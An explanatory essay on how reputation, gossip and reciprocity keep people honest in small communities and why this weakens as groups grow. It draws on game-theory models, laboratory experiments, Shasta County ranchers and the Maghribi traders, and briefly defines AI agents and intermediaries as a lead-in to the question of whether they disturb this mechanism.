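# Reputation in small communities and whether AI agents erode it

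## How reputation keeps people honest in a small group

Reputation is what third parties believe about someone's past conduct and use to decide how to treat that person. In a village, a trade or a volunteer software project, it serves much of the purpose that contracts and courts serve elsewhere. Members find out who cheats, tell each other and stop helping the cheat, so it is in their interest to be honest even where nobody enforces a law. Biologists, economists and legal scholars have studied this mechanism for decades, using mathematical models, games played for money and fieldwork.

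Reputation works best in a small community, meaning a group in which most members can learn about most others from experience or from someone they know. The number of people matters less than how well they know each other, so several hundred ranchers who have lived beside each other for two generations can form a small community, while forty strangers on a bus do not.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions, such as sending messages or submitting code, with little supervision. Agents can speak for members of a group, pose as members, or join under their own names. Whether they erode reputation depends on which part of its mechanism they disturb, so we first need to understand how reputation works when only people take part.

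### Trust, reputation and who repays a favour

On a street where neighbours lend each other tools, Ben asks Anna for her drill. He might break it or keep it, and Anna's trust is her willingness to depend on him despite that risk. Ben's reputation is what she has already heard about him, for instance that he returned Carla's ladder with a bent rung. Trust and reputation often go together, but not always. Anna may lend the drill to a brother-in-law whom the whole street considers careless, or refuse a neighbour with a spotless reputation because the drill was expensive.

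Anna has two selfish reasons to lend to Ben. She may want to borrow his lawnmower in spring. This is direct reciprocity, which means helping someone because that same person may later help or refuse you. Or she may expect Carla and the rest of the street to hear that she is generous. This is indirect reciprocity, which means helping someone because others will learn of it and treat you accordingly. In his review of the theory, *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* (2015), the mathematician Karl Sigmund sums up indirect reciprocity as "You scratch my back, and someone will scratch yours". He admits that this sounds like a dubious promise, since it is unclear why a third person should return a favor that Anna did for Ben.

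Direct reciprocity depends on what Anna herself remembers about Ben, whereas indirect reciprocity draws on a group's collective memory, as *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* puts it. This shared memory greatly helps someone who deals with many people a few times each, provided the information reaches them.

### The donation game

Theorists model the tool-lending street as a two-player game. A donor can give up an amount c to provide a recipient with a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither gains or loses anything. Chance decides who plays which role, and the same pair almost never meets again, so players can't rely on direct reciprocity. In any single meeting, the donor does better by refusing. Yet if everyone helps, each member gains b − c from one turn as donor and one as recipient, while a group in which everyone refuses gains nothing.

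In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) worked out when helping can survive in this game. It depends on observability, q, the probability that a person knows the reputation of the one they are dealing with.

Suppose everyone in the group helps by default and refuses only those they know to be cheats. Strangers get the benefit of the doubt. Now compare an honest member with a lone cheat who never helps, over one turn as donor and one as recipient. The honest member pays c and later receives b, for a total of b − c. The cheat pays nothing. With probability q the cheat meets a donor who knows, and gets nothing. With probability 1 − q the donor does not know, and the cheat collects b. On average the cheat earns (1 − q)b. Honesty therefore pays when

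b − c > (1 − q)b

and, after taking b from both sides and rearranging, when

q > c/b.

The fraction c/b is the cost-to-benefit ratio: what helping costs the helper, divided by what it is worth to the one helped. (The payoff table in *Dynamic utility*, a paper on mechanisms of cooperation, yields this short derivation. Nowak and Sigmund reached the same condition by following reputations round by round.)

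If lending a drill is 1 unit of trouble for Anna and saves Ben 3, honesty is the better policy only when q, the share of lenders who know who cheats, exceeds one third. When half of the lenders know, an honest neighbour gains 2 units overall and a cheat gains 1.5. When only one in five knows, the honest neighbour still gains 2, but the cheat gains 2.4. The group needs to know less when a favour is less trouble to give and more valuable to receive. Neighbours who only have to hand over a spare key, for example, need very little gossip to keep each other honest.

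The condition is necessary but not sufficient for cooperation. A cheat starts with a good reputation and benefits from it until someone sees them refuse to help, so people must also interact often enough for a bad reputation to affect how others treat the cheat. Nowak and Sigmund put the minimum average number of rounds at (bq + c)/(bq − c), where each person either gives or receives in each round. With c = 1 and b = 3, the minimum is 5 rounds when q is 0.5 and 11 when q is 0.4.

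Enough people must also already be refusing cheats. In the simple payoff table, with the same costs and q at one half, honest members who refuse known cheats do better than cheats only if they make up more than half of the group. Below that share, cheats do better and spread, so the arrangement is harder to start than to keep going.

Nowak and Sigmund note that their result closely resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which animals evolve to help kin when their relatedness exceeds c/b. In the donation game, acquaintance takes the place of relatedness.

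### Refusing a cheat without looking like one

A group still needs a rule for turning conduct into reputation. Nowak and Sigmund studied a very simple one called image scoring. Everyone starts at zero, gains a point for each favour given and loses a point for each refusal. Members help anyone whose score is high enough.

In one simulation, Nowak and Sigmund gave each of 100 players a random minimum score for deciding whom to help. Some minimums were low enough that the player helped everyone, and others so high that the player helped nobody. Players had an average of only 2.5 interactions in a lifetime, and those who earned more left more offspring. After 166 generations, the only remaining strategy was to help anyone whose score was zero or better. When Nowak and Sigmund added occasional mutations, however, cooperation repeatedly collapsed and recovered. In a group without cheats, people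 who help everyone do just as well as people who check scores first, so their numbers can grow by chance. When there are too many of them, cheats return and exploit them until stricter players drive the cheats out again.

Image scoring has a worse problem. Suppose that on the tool-lending street, Ben has kept Carla's ladder. He asks Anna for her drill, and she refuses, as the rule requires. But the score records only that Anna refused someone, so she loses a point, and Dave, going by her score, may turn her down next week. If she looks after her own interests, she will lend Ben the drill to protect her score, and once everyone reasons this way, nobody punishes Ben. Odouard and Price (2022) note this contradiction in *Tit for Tattling*. Image scoring lowers people's scores for refusing to help cheats, but it relies on those refusals to discourage cheating. In the version that Sigmund reviews,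 where people sometimes fail to deliver help they meant to give, cooperation under this rule lasts for a while and eventually collapses.

The economist Robert Sugden had described a repair in 1986. Under his rule of standing, everyone begins in good standing and loses it only by refusing someone who is also in good standing. Anna can turn Ben away at no cost to her name. A stricter relative, stern judging, goes further and marks down anyone who helps a cheat. The three rules differ only in how they treat dealings with people of bad reputation:

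| What the donor did | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a person with a good name | good | good | good |
| Refused a person with a good name | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped a person with a bad name | good | good | bad |
| Refused a person with a bad name | bad | good | good |

Two theorists, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa, then searched all such rules in which the verdict on an act depends on the act itself, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own reputation. That makes eight situations with two possible verdicts each, or 256 ways of judging. Combined with 16 ways of acting on the verdicts, it gives 4,096 strategies. Only eight of the ways of judging could sustain cooperation, each with a matching way of acting, and researchers call them the leading eight. According to *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, a group that follows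 these norms earns close to the maximum of b − c per game, even with some mistakes in action and reporting, and even when the benefit of a favour, b, is only slightly greater than its cost, c.

According to Sigmund, all eight norms agree that helping a good person is always good, refusing a good person is always bad, and a good person who refuses a bad one stays good. They differ on how to judge a good person who helps a bad one, a bad person who helps a bad one, and a bad person who refuses a bad one. Each of these three acts can be judged good or bad, which gives eight possible norms. Image scoring is not one of them because it counts even a justified refusal as bad.

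This success depended on the whole group sharing one opinion of each member. Sigmund describes simulations by Satoshi Uchida in which every player keeps a private list and sees only some of what happens. Stern judging fails under these conditions. If Anna thinks Ben is a cheat and Dave thinks he is honest, Anna's refusal to help Ben looks right to her and wrong to Dave, so one disagreement leads to another. In the long run, each opinion is as likely to be good as bad.

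Standing copes much better with failed favours. Sigmund's approximation for the share of good opinions is 1/(1 + √ε), where ε is the chance that an intended favour fails. At a failure rate of 1 percent, about 91 percent of opinions stay good. The approximation treats people's opinions as independent, which is nearly true only when few people witness each act. Standing also requires subtler judgement. To tell a justified refusal from a selfish one, people have to agree on who deserved help, and they can only do that if they talk.

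### Gossip

Most members of a group see very little of what the others do, so most reputations spread through gossip, which is talk about the conduct of someone who is absent. *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* describes gossip as a uniquely human addition to forms of reputation found in other animals.

Suppose Ben has thirty possible lenders and only Carla knows about the ladder. Then q is 1/30 and Ben can carry on. If Carla tells ten of the others, q rises to 11/30, or about 37 percent. That is just past the one-third threshold in the drill example, so Ben now loses more from his habit than he gains.

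Gossip is also an easy way to punish people. If Carla confronts Ben, she might start a feud, whereas a word to Dave takes almost no effort and carries little risk. There is still some risk, as *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* points out, because Ben may learn who has been talking about him.

But gossip can also be false. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* makes explicit that the usual explanation of how gossip supports cooperation holds only if the gossip contains real information. Carla may exaggerate because she dislikes Ben, or keep quiet because she is afraid of him. Motive seems to matter in practice too. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* reports in its title that gossip helps only when the people spreading it mean to help the group. One way to measure the damage is the report error e, the probability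 that a report about someone's conduct is the opposite of the truth. When e reaches one half, listening to gossip is no better than guessing.

Odouard and Price object that most models assume people report honestly and share what they know, and they tried to model a group that keeps its own gossip honest. In their model, third parties judge how people talk as well as how they act. Liars and people who withhold what they know lose reputation, just as cheats do. Honest talk and cooperation can then sustain each other, but only if people occasionally make mistakes. Without mistakes, everyone behaves alike, so nobody finds out which members would mishandle a cheat, and the group is unprepared when a real cheat arrives.

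An experiment by Ralf Sommerfeld, Manfred Milinski and colleagues showed that people give gossip a great deal of weight. Players deciding whether to give money to someone saw that person's actual record alongside a rumour, planted by the experimenters, that called the person a generous benefactor or a nasty miser. Max Planck Research's *Egoism May Facilitate Cooperation* (2008) reports that cooperation rose by about 20 percent after a good rumour and fell by about 20 percent after a bad one, whatever the record showed. The gossip that players wrote themselves was mostly accurate, and it became more reliable when several people made the same statement. Listening to gossip therefore served players well when it came from people who had seen how the person behaved, but it also let anyone willing to invent a rumour mislead them.

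### What happens when people play

Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, ran the best-known early test of indirect reciprocity with people. Seventy-nine people played the donation game for real money, in seven groups of ten and one of nine. Players knew each other only by number, each had six chances to give, and a public screen displayed their past choices. Players were unlikely to be able to repay a favour directly, but they still gave more often to people who had been generous to others.

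*Cooperation through Image Scoring* (Russell and colleagues, 2020), a replication, reports the average scores of those who received money and those who did not, which the original report left out. Sixty people in London played in six groups of ten. Each started with £4 and played twelve rounds against hidden partners. A donor could give up 50p so that the recipient got £2. Before choosing, the donor saw how the recipient had behaved in up to five recent turns as donor. Recipients who got money had image scores averaging 0.92 above their group's mean for that round, while those who were refused averaged 0.46 below it. A difference that large would arise by chance about 1.5 percent of the time.

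The effect is real but not overwhelming. The comparison leaves out eleven players who always gave or never gave, and a second analysis found a significant effect only when it also excluded them. However, Russell and colleagues counted nine earlier experiments that used the same basic game, and all nine had results in the same direction.

More awkward for the theory, people who gave more often took home less money (a correlation of −0.52), and Russell and colleagues say the same of the original experiment. They think the game was too short for people to recoup what they gave through a good reputation. Another reason is probably that a bad score did little harm, because players gave on roughly 70 percent of their chances, often to partners with poor records. In the formula, q is how far cheating lowers someone's chance of getting help, assuming that everyone who knows about a cheat refuses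 to help. These donors could see the record and frequently ignored it. For honesty to be profitable at these stakes, a bad record had to cut the chance of help by more than a quarter.

It is also uncertain whether people judge refusals as the leading eight require. *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (Milinski, Semmann and colleagues, 2001) tested whether human players used image scoring or standing and found no sign of the standing rule, although another early experiment did. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) asked people to rate everyday scenarios. Respondents withheld judgement on justified refusals, calling them neither good nor bad. Sigmund suspects that tracking who deserved what is too taxing. If so, real groups use a cruder rule than the theory recommends, and something else must compensate.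 Longer acquaintance is a good candidate, since people who know someone well will not think less of them for a single refusal.

### Cattle and neighbours in Shasta County

The classic case of a group whose members have known each other for years and have real stakes in their dealings is the ranching country of Shasta County, in northern California. The law professor Robert Ellickson went there to test a thought experiment by the economist Ronald Coase, in which a rancher and a farmer start from their legal rights and bargain over the damage done by straying cattle. Shasta County suited the test because its government had changed those rights, area by area, dozens of times since 1945. A cattle owner owes compensation for any damage in "closed range" but mostly does not in "open range".

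*Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) found that the legal difference between open and closed range hardly mattered to how neighbours dealt with stray cattle. Of 25 landowners interviewed, 21 knew which kind of range they lived in, but most cattlemen believed that an owner should keep his animals off a neighbour's grass in either. When a cow strayed, the neighbour telephoned, and a decent owner fetched it promptly and apologised. In most years nobody in the county filed a private lawsuit over trespassing livestock. An adjuster for the company that insured most of the ranchers could not recall any rancher making a claim for trespass damage in twenty years.

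Much of this order depended on direct reciprocity. Neighbours shared water, fence repairs and a volunteer fire department, expected to go on doing so, and kept rough mental accounts of who owed whom. One man lost six or seven tons of hay, worth $300 to $500, to the cattle of a rancher Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. Ellis offered him hay from his barn, but the man declined, partly because he preferred that Ellis owe him.

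When one neighbour continued to owe another, residents turned to indirect reciprocity. Gossip was the mildest sanction and usually worked, because nearly everyone cared about being known as a good neighbour. Families who had ranched there for generations feared permanent damage to their reputation. One resident deliberately spread word that a cattleman had been rude when collecting his animals, and got an apology.

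Concern for reputation did not restrain Ellis, who let his herds roam and seemed not to care what the smaller landowners thought. They guessed that he would at least care what other big operators thought, so they complained to the Cattlemen's Association. He was indifferent to that too, which the association's president attributed to his having lived in the county for only about a decade. His neighbours then petitioned the county government for a change in the law that would have made him liable. According to one resident, some of them also stole his cattle.

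Ellis shows why Shasta County is imperfect evidence for the effect of reputation alone. Six landowners readily told Ellickson that they had threatened to kill a straying animal, and he regarded fear of such retaliation as a major reason for good behaviour. His interviews cannot separate the effect of reputation from that of retaliation, but they do show that people tried gossip before retaliation and that gossip was enough for most of their neighbours.

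### What the mechanism needs

On the tool-lending street and in Shasta County, the person who earned a reputation was also the person who acted, wrote and spoke. AI systems can separate these roles. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. If a program answers Ben's request for the drill on Anna's behalf, Anna is its principal. An AI intermediary is an AI system that writes, acts or judges between two people who deal with each other, such as a program that drafts Ben's apology to Carla or one that tells Anna what the street thinks of Ben.

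With or without such systems in the middle, reputation keeps people honest only under four conditions:

1. Others see what people do. Enough of the group must learn how a member behaved, from watching or from talk, for q to exceed c/b.
2. Reports are mostly true. People act on rumours even with the facts in front of them, so report error has to stay well below one half.
3. Names last. Past conduct counts only under a persistent identity, a name or account that stays with the same party. When Milinski's players had to continue under new, neutral names, they stopped contributing to the common pot.
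4. Sanctions hurt. Members must actually refuse the cheat, without ruining their own names by doing so, and the cheat must need what they refuse. Frank Ellis had a terrible reputation among his neighbours and went on running his cattle.

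## Why reputation weakens as a group grows

Honesty is the better strategy on the tool-lending street when q > c/b, where q is the chance that a lender knows the reputation of the person asking. The number of residents does not appear in this condition, so growth matters only if it lowers q. It probably does, because nobody can keep track of everyone in a large town.

Suppose each member of a group of N people knows the reputations of K others, and requests for help are equally likely to come from anyone. A lender then knows K of the N − 1 people who might ask, so

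q = K/(N − 1).

Honesty pays while K/(N − 1) is greater than c/b or, after rearranging, while

N < 1 + K(b/c).

If each member knows 150 others (K = 150) and favours are worth three times what the lender gives up, the limit on group size is 451 people. In a group of 301, lenders know half of those who might ask, so a cheat does worse than an honest member. In a town of 1,501, they know one in ten, so a cheat does better. If favours were worth ten times what the lender gives up, the limit would rise to 1,501.

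This calculation is crude, mainly because it treats K as fixed and every meeting as random. In practice, people mostly deal with people they already know, and they can ask about strangers.

A group can know a person's reputation without having seen everything that person did. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) shows that unseen acts need not hurt cooperation. If the group sees only half of what Ben does, each act has half the chance of changing his reputation, but the reputation he has lasts twice as long, so the two effects cancel out. A growing group can therefore miss much of what its members do and still cooperate, provided that their reputations reach the people they deal with and they stay long enough to be affected by them.

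### Dunbar's number

The figure of 150 comes from the British anthropologist Robin Dunbar. Primate species with a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. Dunbar fitted a line to this relationship and used it to predict a human group size of 148, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 100 to 230, according to *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, a genetics paper that uses the number. Dunbar meant the figure as an upper value, which groups approach only when hardship makes close bonds worth the effort.

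Counts of people's actual contacts give some support. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* lists about a dozen such counts, which average about 154 people overall. Forty-three Christmas card lists averaged 153.5 people, and the calls of nearly 27,000 European mobile phone users gave an average of 134. But the averages range from 78 to 250, depending on what the researchers counted.

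The primate calculation is even less reliable. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated it with methods that account for the evolutionary relationships between species. Their Bayesian estimates of average human group size fell between 69 and 109, and their least-squares estimates between 16 and 42. The 95 percent intervals ran from 4 to 520 and from 2 to 336, respectively. Dunbar objected to their method and suggested fitting the line by reduced major axis instead. Lindenfors, Lind and Wartel, in *Why we dispute Dunbar's number*, tried that too and got 290, or 404 when they used only monkeys and apes. They consider this method poor and endorse neither figure.

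Each estimate gives a very different limit when we use it as K in the formula, with favours again worth three times their cost:

| Method | K | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, allowing for family relationships | 16–42 | 49–127 |
| Bayesian, allowing for family relationships | 69–109 | 208–328 |
| Dunbar's original line | 148 | 445 |
| Reduced major axis, all primates | 290 | 871 |
| Reduced major axis, monkeys and apes | 404 | 1,213 |

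Even the underlying link between group size and brain size is sensitive to the choice of analysis. In *Whatever you want*, the p-value for male group size ranged from 0.039 to 0.78 depending on which other traits the calculation included, although female group size stayed significant throughout.

So the limit of 451 is only an illustration. Counts of real contacts are better evidence about people than a line fitted to primate data, but they don't measure K either, because Anna can know that Ben is careless with ladders without sending him a Christmas card.

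### Memory, repeat business and asking around

*The role of memory in transition from direct to indirect reciprocity* (Hižak, Gotal Dmitrović and Čubrilo, 2018) simulates groups in which people rely on their own experience. Half the members always cheat. The others cooperate at first, keep a list of those who have cheated them and refuse to cooperate with anyone on it. The list has limited room, entries fade, and a longer list takes more energy to maintain.

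In small groups the list-keepers eventually overtake the cheats, but the time this takes rises steeply with group size. Extrapolating from groups of 40 to 140 suggests that it never happens beyond about 160 members. This limit is close to Dunbar's number, but it depends on the forgetting rate and memory cost that Hižak and colleagues chose.

They then let list-keepers combine their lists whenever two of them met. The list-keepers overtook the cheats about four times faster in small groups and forty times faster in large ones, even when memory carried a larger penalty. Nobody in the simulation lies, but a false accusation would spread as easily as a true one, because anyone on one person's list ends up on both.

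A perfect memory would not remove the limit on personal experience. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2006), in *Legal Institutions and Informal Networks*, studied traders who remember all their own dealings but hear nothing about anyone else's. In each round chance picks one trader, who chooses the most profitable partner in their network. More partners mean better deals, but they also mean that any one partner comes up less often and is less of a loss. The largest number of partners with whom honesty can last is

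n = sδ/(g(1 − δ)),

rounded down. Here s is the chance of being the one who chooses, δ is how much a trader values the next round relative to this one, and g is the extra gain from cheating. Take a trader who chooses once in a hundred rounds, values the next round at 99.9 percent of the present one and could gain 0.5 by cheating on a deal worth at most 1. That trader can keep honest relations with 19 partners. With a twentieth, each partner becomes worth cheating.

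Asking around extends the reach of reputation much further. The economist Avinash Dixit (2007), in *Economic Governance 2*, a set of lecture notes, gives the probability that two people in a group of n have at least one acquaintance in common, when any two people know each other with probability p:

A = 1 − (1 − p²)ⁿ⁻².

If each person knows 150 others at random, two people in a town of 10,000 have about an 89 percent chance of sharing an acquaintance. The chance falls to 20 percent in a city of 100,000 and about 2 percent in a city of a million. So if every lender asked all their acquaintances before deciding and got truthful answers, the threshold of one third would be met in groups of up to roughly 55,000 people instead of 451.

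That is far too optimistic for a real town, because Anna's friends mostly know each other, so their knowledge overlaps, and she will not call 150 people about a drill. Still, it means that the limit on a group's size depends at least as much on how well news spreads as on how much anyone can remember.

### Dixit's circle of traders

To study how news travels, Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, placed traders around a circle. Distance along the circle can stand for geography, but also for differences in language, custom or line of business. The lecture notes set out the model in steps:

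1. Each trader meets one partner in each of two periods. The chance of meeting someone at distance x falls in proportion to e^(−αx), so most meetings are with neighbours.
2. If a trader cheats in the first period, someone at distance y from the victim hears of it with probability e^(−βy).
3. The possible gain from honest trade rises in proportion to e^(θx), because people who live far apart or differ from each other have more to offer each other.
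4. A trader who cheats gains immediately but risks a worse deal in the second period, if the next partner has heard. Honesty lasts only where the expected loss is larger than the gain.

Honesty therefore holds between traders who are close enough. In a small world, everyone is close enough for all trade to be honest. This stops being true when the world grows beyond a critical size, which Dixit calls L* and measures as half the distance around the circle.

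Dixit found that a larger world can shrink the range of honest trade, not just add some dishonest trade at the edges. If Omar lives in a circular world of exactly the critical size, he is indifferent between dealing honestly with Paula, who lives directly opposite, and cheating her. Suppose new people then settle on the far side of the circle. If Omar travels the old critical distance, he now reaches Paula in one direction and Petra in the other, with the newcomers living between them.

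If Omar cheats Paula, Petra may not hear about it. In the smaller world the two women would have lived at the same spot, so Petra would certainly have heard. Cheating Paula is therefore safer than before, but Omar also has more to lose, because the newcomers are likely to hear from Paula and he could miss profitable trades with them. In Dixit's numerical calculations, the loss of news outweighs the added trading opportunities for plausible values, so Omar now cheats Paula and deals honestly only with people closer to home. As the world grows without limit, the distance over which people deal honestly settles at a fixed value or, if news fades quickly enough, falls to zero.

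The alternative is to pay for enforcement from outside, such as courts. Dixit gives the average gain from trade when honesty reaches distance X in a world of size L:

V = α/(α − θ) × (1 − e^(−(α−θ)X))/(1 − e^(−αL)).

Suppose α = 2, θ = 1, an honest trade with an immediate neighbour is worth 1, and the critical size is 1. At that size everyone is honest without courts, and V is 1.46. If the world doubles in size and the reach of honesty shrinks to 0.8, V falls to 1.12. Courts that made all trade honest would raise V to 1.76, but if they cost each trader 0.6, the net result is 1.16, only slightly better than having no courts. In an enormous world, V with courts approaches 2, or 1.40 after paying for them.

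In this example, people do best in a small world that relies on reputation and second best in an enormous world with courts. They do worst in a medium-sized world, which is too large for gossip and too small to make good use of courts. A large world may never regain what the small one had, a possibility Dixit jokingly calls an "anti-globalization theorem". He also concedes that he compared worlds of different sizes without modelling how people get from one to another. That is a serious gap, because a community that has grown too large to rely on reputation may go years before anyone organises a replacement.

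The outside enforcer can also be a private party. Dixit models someone who keeps records of cheating and sells them, as some Sicilian mafiosi did. The danger is that the seller takes money from a cheat to keep quiet. Suppose mutual honesty is worth 3 to each trader, mutual cheating 1, and cheating an honest partner 5, and that people discount the future at 20 percent per period. The seller's fee must be at least 0.4, or the seller would gain more by betraying a customer than by keeping one. It can't exceed 1.6, or customers would rather cheat and lose the service. At a discount rate above 50 percent, no fee meets both conditions.

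Formal enforcement can also weaken the reputational enforcement it supplements. Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, extended Dixit's circle and found that courts and communities suit different kinds of trade. But when people can sue, some will deal with a known cheat they would otherwise have turned away, so a bad reputation does the cheat less harm. This kind of change may come suddenly. In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's computations, legal contracts hardly affect informal networks while law is expensive, but once it is cheap enough, small further reductions in its cost dramatically affect the size of the networks.

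### Cooperation among complete strangers

Some game theorists have argued that large groups can cooperate without individual reputations. *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) explains the best-known results, by Michihiro Kandori in 1992 and Glenn Ellison in 1994. In these models, people repeatedly meet in random pairs and can gain by cheating their current partner. They never learn whom they have met or what happens in other meetings, so q is zero.

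In Kandori's solution, cheating is contagious. Everyone starts by cooperating, but anyone who has ever met a cheat cheats from then on. The number of cheats roughly doubles each round at first, so a large enough population has about a thousand after ten rounds and a million after twenty. Someone who cares enough about the future will not cheat first, because the cheating would eventually spread back to them.

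One problem is that someone who meets the first cheat may prefer to keep cooperating, in the hope of slowing the collapse. Kandori could rule this out only where a person who cooperates with a cheat loses a great deal, and that loss must become implausibly large as the population grows. The other problem is that a single mistake eventually ends cooperation throughout the group.

Ellison softened the punishment by adding a public random draw after each round, which can trigger an amnesty that returns everyone to cooperation. He set the chance of an amnesty so that the threat of collapse is just enough to stop honest people from cheating first. Those who have already met a cheat then prefer to join in, because one more cheat makes less difference when there are already several. This version works even if being cheated is not especially harmful, and it tolerates mistakes if they are rare enough.

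In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) surveys this work and thinks its conclusion is too optimistic. He agrees that size alone does not prevent cooperation. If everyone could see everything, ten thousand people would need no more patience to cooperate than ten. But large groups contain some people who cheat whatever the consequences, and contagion cannot sustain cooperation when such people are present.

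Suppose each person has a one percent chance of being an incorrigible cheat. A population of 10,000 will have about a hundred, but nobody knows whether the number is 100 or 101. If an ordinary member starts cheating all the time, the population behaves almost as it would with one more incorrigible cheat, which was about equally likely. The ordinary member therefore loses almost nothing by cheating. Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya proved that, because this is true of everyone, cooperation all but disappears in a large enough population, however patient its members are.

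Recognising each other is enough when each pair meets often, because people can then rely on direct reciprocity. It is not enough when any two people seldom meet, because each person learns from a meeting only whether that partner cooperated that time. In a group of 1,000, a person who has one meeting a day needs nearly three years to check on everybody once, and a punishment that far off deters nobody. Seeing a fixed number of additional acts each day does not solve the problem, because checking on everybody will still take too long once the group is large enough.

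Gossip helps. If two people talk before they deal with each other, and each passes on an opinion of everyone else, the amount a person learns in one meeting grows with the group. Wolitzky and Sugaya showed that cooperation is then possible again under fairly mild conditions. Large groups need to sanction particular people, which requires a great deal of talk about them. Contagion uses neither targeted sanctions nor such talk, so a few people who always cheat are enough to make it fail.

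*Group size and cooperation among strangers* (Duffy and Xie, 2016) tested contagion in the laboratory. Participants knew how many of the other players were computer programs following the contagion strategy. When all the others were programs, people cooperated fairly well, and they cooperated more in sets of six than in pairs because more players saw each act of cheating. Cooperation fell significantly as human players replaced programs. Duffy and Xie attribute this to uncertainty about what other people would do, which the theory assumes players don't have.

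Another difficulty is that honest dealings sometimes fail. Deliveries go missing, borrowed drills burn out, and neighbours can't always tell bad luck from dishonesty. In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) modelled a large community in which everyone can see a partner's full record of successes and failures, but not the reasons for them. They calculated the highest average payoff the community can sustain, counting full cooperation as 1. If one in nine honest dealings fails, the limit is 0.97 when cheating gains an extra 0.1, and 0.81 when it gains an extra 0.4. Cooperation is impossible when the extra gain is above 0.5.

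Fixed partnerships also suffer from honest failures and temptation, but less. When a partnership breaks down, it affects two people, while in a community the punishment spreads to innocent members. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are comparatively good at supporting small favours and introductions, and that people should leave high-stakes dealings to long-standing partners. So a growing community may lose its ability to enforce repayment of large loans but still ensure that people return a borrowed ladder.

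### The Maghribi traders

Evidence from real communities mostly concerns social distance, and it fits Dixit's circle reasonably well. Wolitzky describes research by Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty in rural western Kenya. Where several ethnic groups shared a school, committees put less pressure on parents who were behind on fees, schools had less money, and villagers took worse care of their wells. Miguel and Gugerty think sanctions work within an ethnic group because its members are in constant touch, but fail between groups. In experiments in Kampala, people were more generous to members of their own ethnic group, but only when the recipient could see who was giving. This suggests that concern about consequences motivated them more than simple favouritism did.

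The classic historical case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked across the Mediterranean from North Africa in the eleventh century. The economic historian Avner Greif argued that they kept their overseas agents honest by writing to each other about misconduct and refusing to hire anyone who had cheated a fellow Maghribi. Dixit (2004), in *Two-Tier Market Institutions*, uses Greif's account to show the drawbacks of relying on reputation. Writing letters took effort, and merchants trusted letters only from people they knew well enough. When new markets opened, the Maghribis looked for other Maghribis to represent them there. They rarely used Muslims or even other Jews, although such agents would have been very profitable if the merchants could have trusted them.

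Greif found that Genoese merchants, who relied on formal contracts and a central system for settling disputes, coped better as Mediterranean trade expanded in the late medieval period. Dixit's circle model predicts this result when a world becomes too large for honesty to be self-enforcing.

But the comparison involves only two groups, and they differed in other ways. Greif says that Genoese family firms could outlive their founders, whereas a Maghribi trader's business dissolved when he died and his sons had to start afresh. He also considered Genoese society more open to innovation. Either difference could explain part of Genoa's success.

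Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie dispute whether the Maghribis relied on collective reputation. They argue that the surviving letters do not show a coalition that punished cheats together, and that the Maghribis used courts. Greif has defended his reading. The letters are hard to interpret partly because so few mention misconduct. One would expect that if the threat of exclusion worked, but it also leaves historians with very few cases of anyone carrying it out.

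Many accounts attribute Europe's later shift to formal enforcement to stronger governments. Masten and Prüfer attribute it to better ships, which made long voyages cheaper and safer and so changed what merchants traded and with whom. In their model this change at first favours enforcement by a merchant community and later undermines it, even if the quality of the courts stays the same.

### Making strangers less strange

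Leeson (2008), in *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange*, argues that people can change how far apart they are, whereas the distances in Dixit's circle are fixed. For example, a stranger might adopt the other group's customs before any deal to show that he can be trusted. Leeson accepts that collective punishment breaks down in large and diverse populations, but thinks such signals can still sustain widespread trade. He cites trade between groups in precolonial Africa as evidence.

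Signals work only while people can read them, and Leeson (2005), in *Endogenizing fractionalization*, argues that colonial institutions in Africa harmed trade between groups by making these signals unreliable. If he is right, some of the mistrust that economists blame on ethnic diversity came from losing signals that had helped people overcome it.

Another approach is to keep track of groups instead of individuals. Dixit describes what Greif called the community responsibility system. In late medieval Europe, a merchant's clothes, speech and choice of inn showed which city he came from. If he cheated someone abroad, his whole city was liable and recovered the money from him at home, where everybody knew him. Foreigners had to know the reputation of a few dozen cities at most, instead of thousands of merchants.

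Judging people by their group is risky because it can lead to cooperation only within groups as easily as cooperation with everyone. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (Masuda, 2012) models people who know the individuals in their own group but give each outside group a single reputation. Masuda checked 4,096 combinations of rules for judging conduct. Some sustain cooperation with everyone and others only within the group, but none can sustain both outcomes. When people apply the same standard to dealings with insiders and outsiders, only cooperation with everyone survives. Favouritism can last only under a double standard, where cheating a reputable outsider doesn't harm a person's reputation.

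### Small groups linked by their monitors

Dixit proposes keeping monitoring local and sharing only the results. His example is the diamond trade, based on research by the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein. The trade's world federation linked twenty exchanges. The most important, in New York, had about 2,000 members. Each exchange settled disputes over its own deals. If a trader refused to pay what the arbitrators had awarded, every exchange posted his name and photograph in its clubroom. This seldom happened, since New York's arbitrators reached only 30 to 40 judgments a year.

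Dixit worked out when such a system is cheaper than a single monitor for everyone. He again puts traders on a circle, now with circumference C and D trades per unit of length. Checking on a trade costs φ for each unit of distance from the monitor, since local people know more and notice more. A single monitor for the whole circle therefore costs

φDC²/4.

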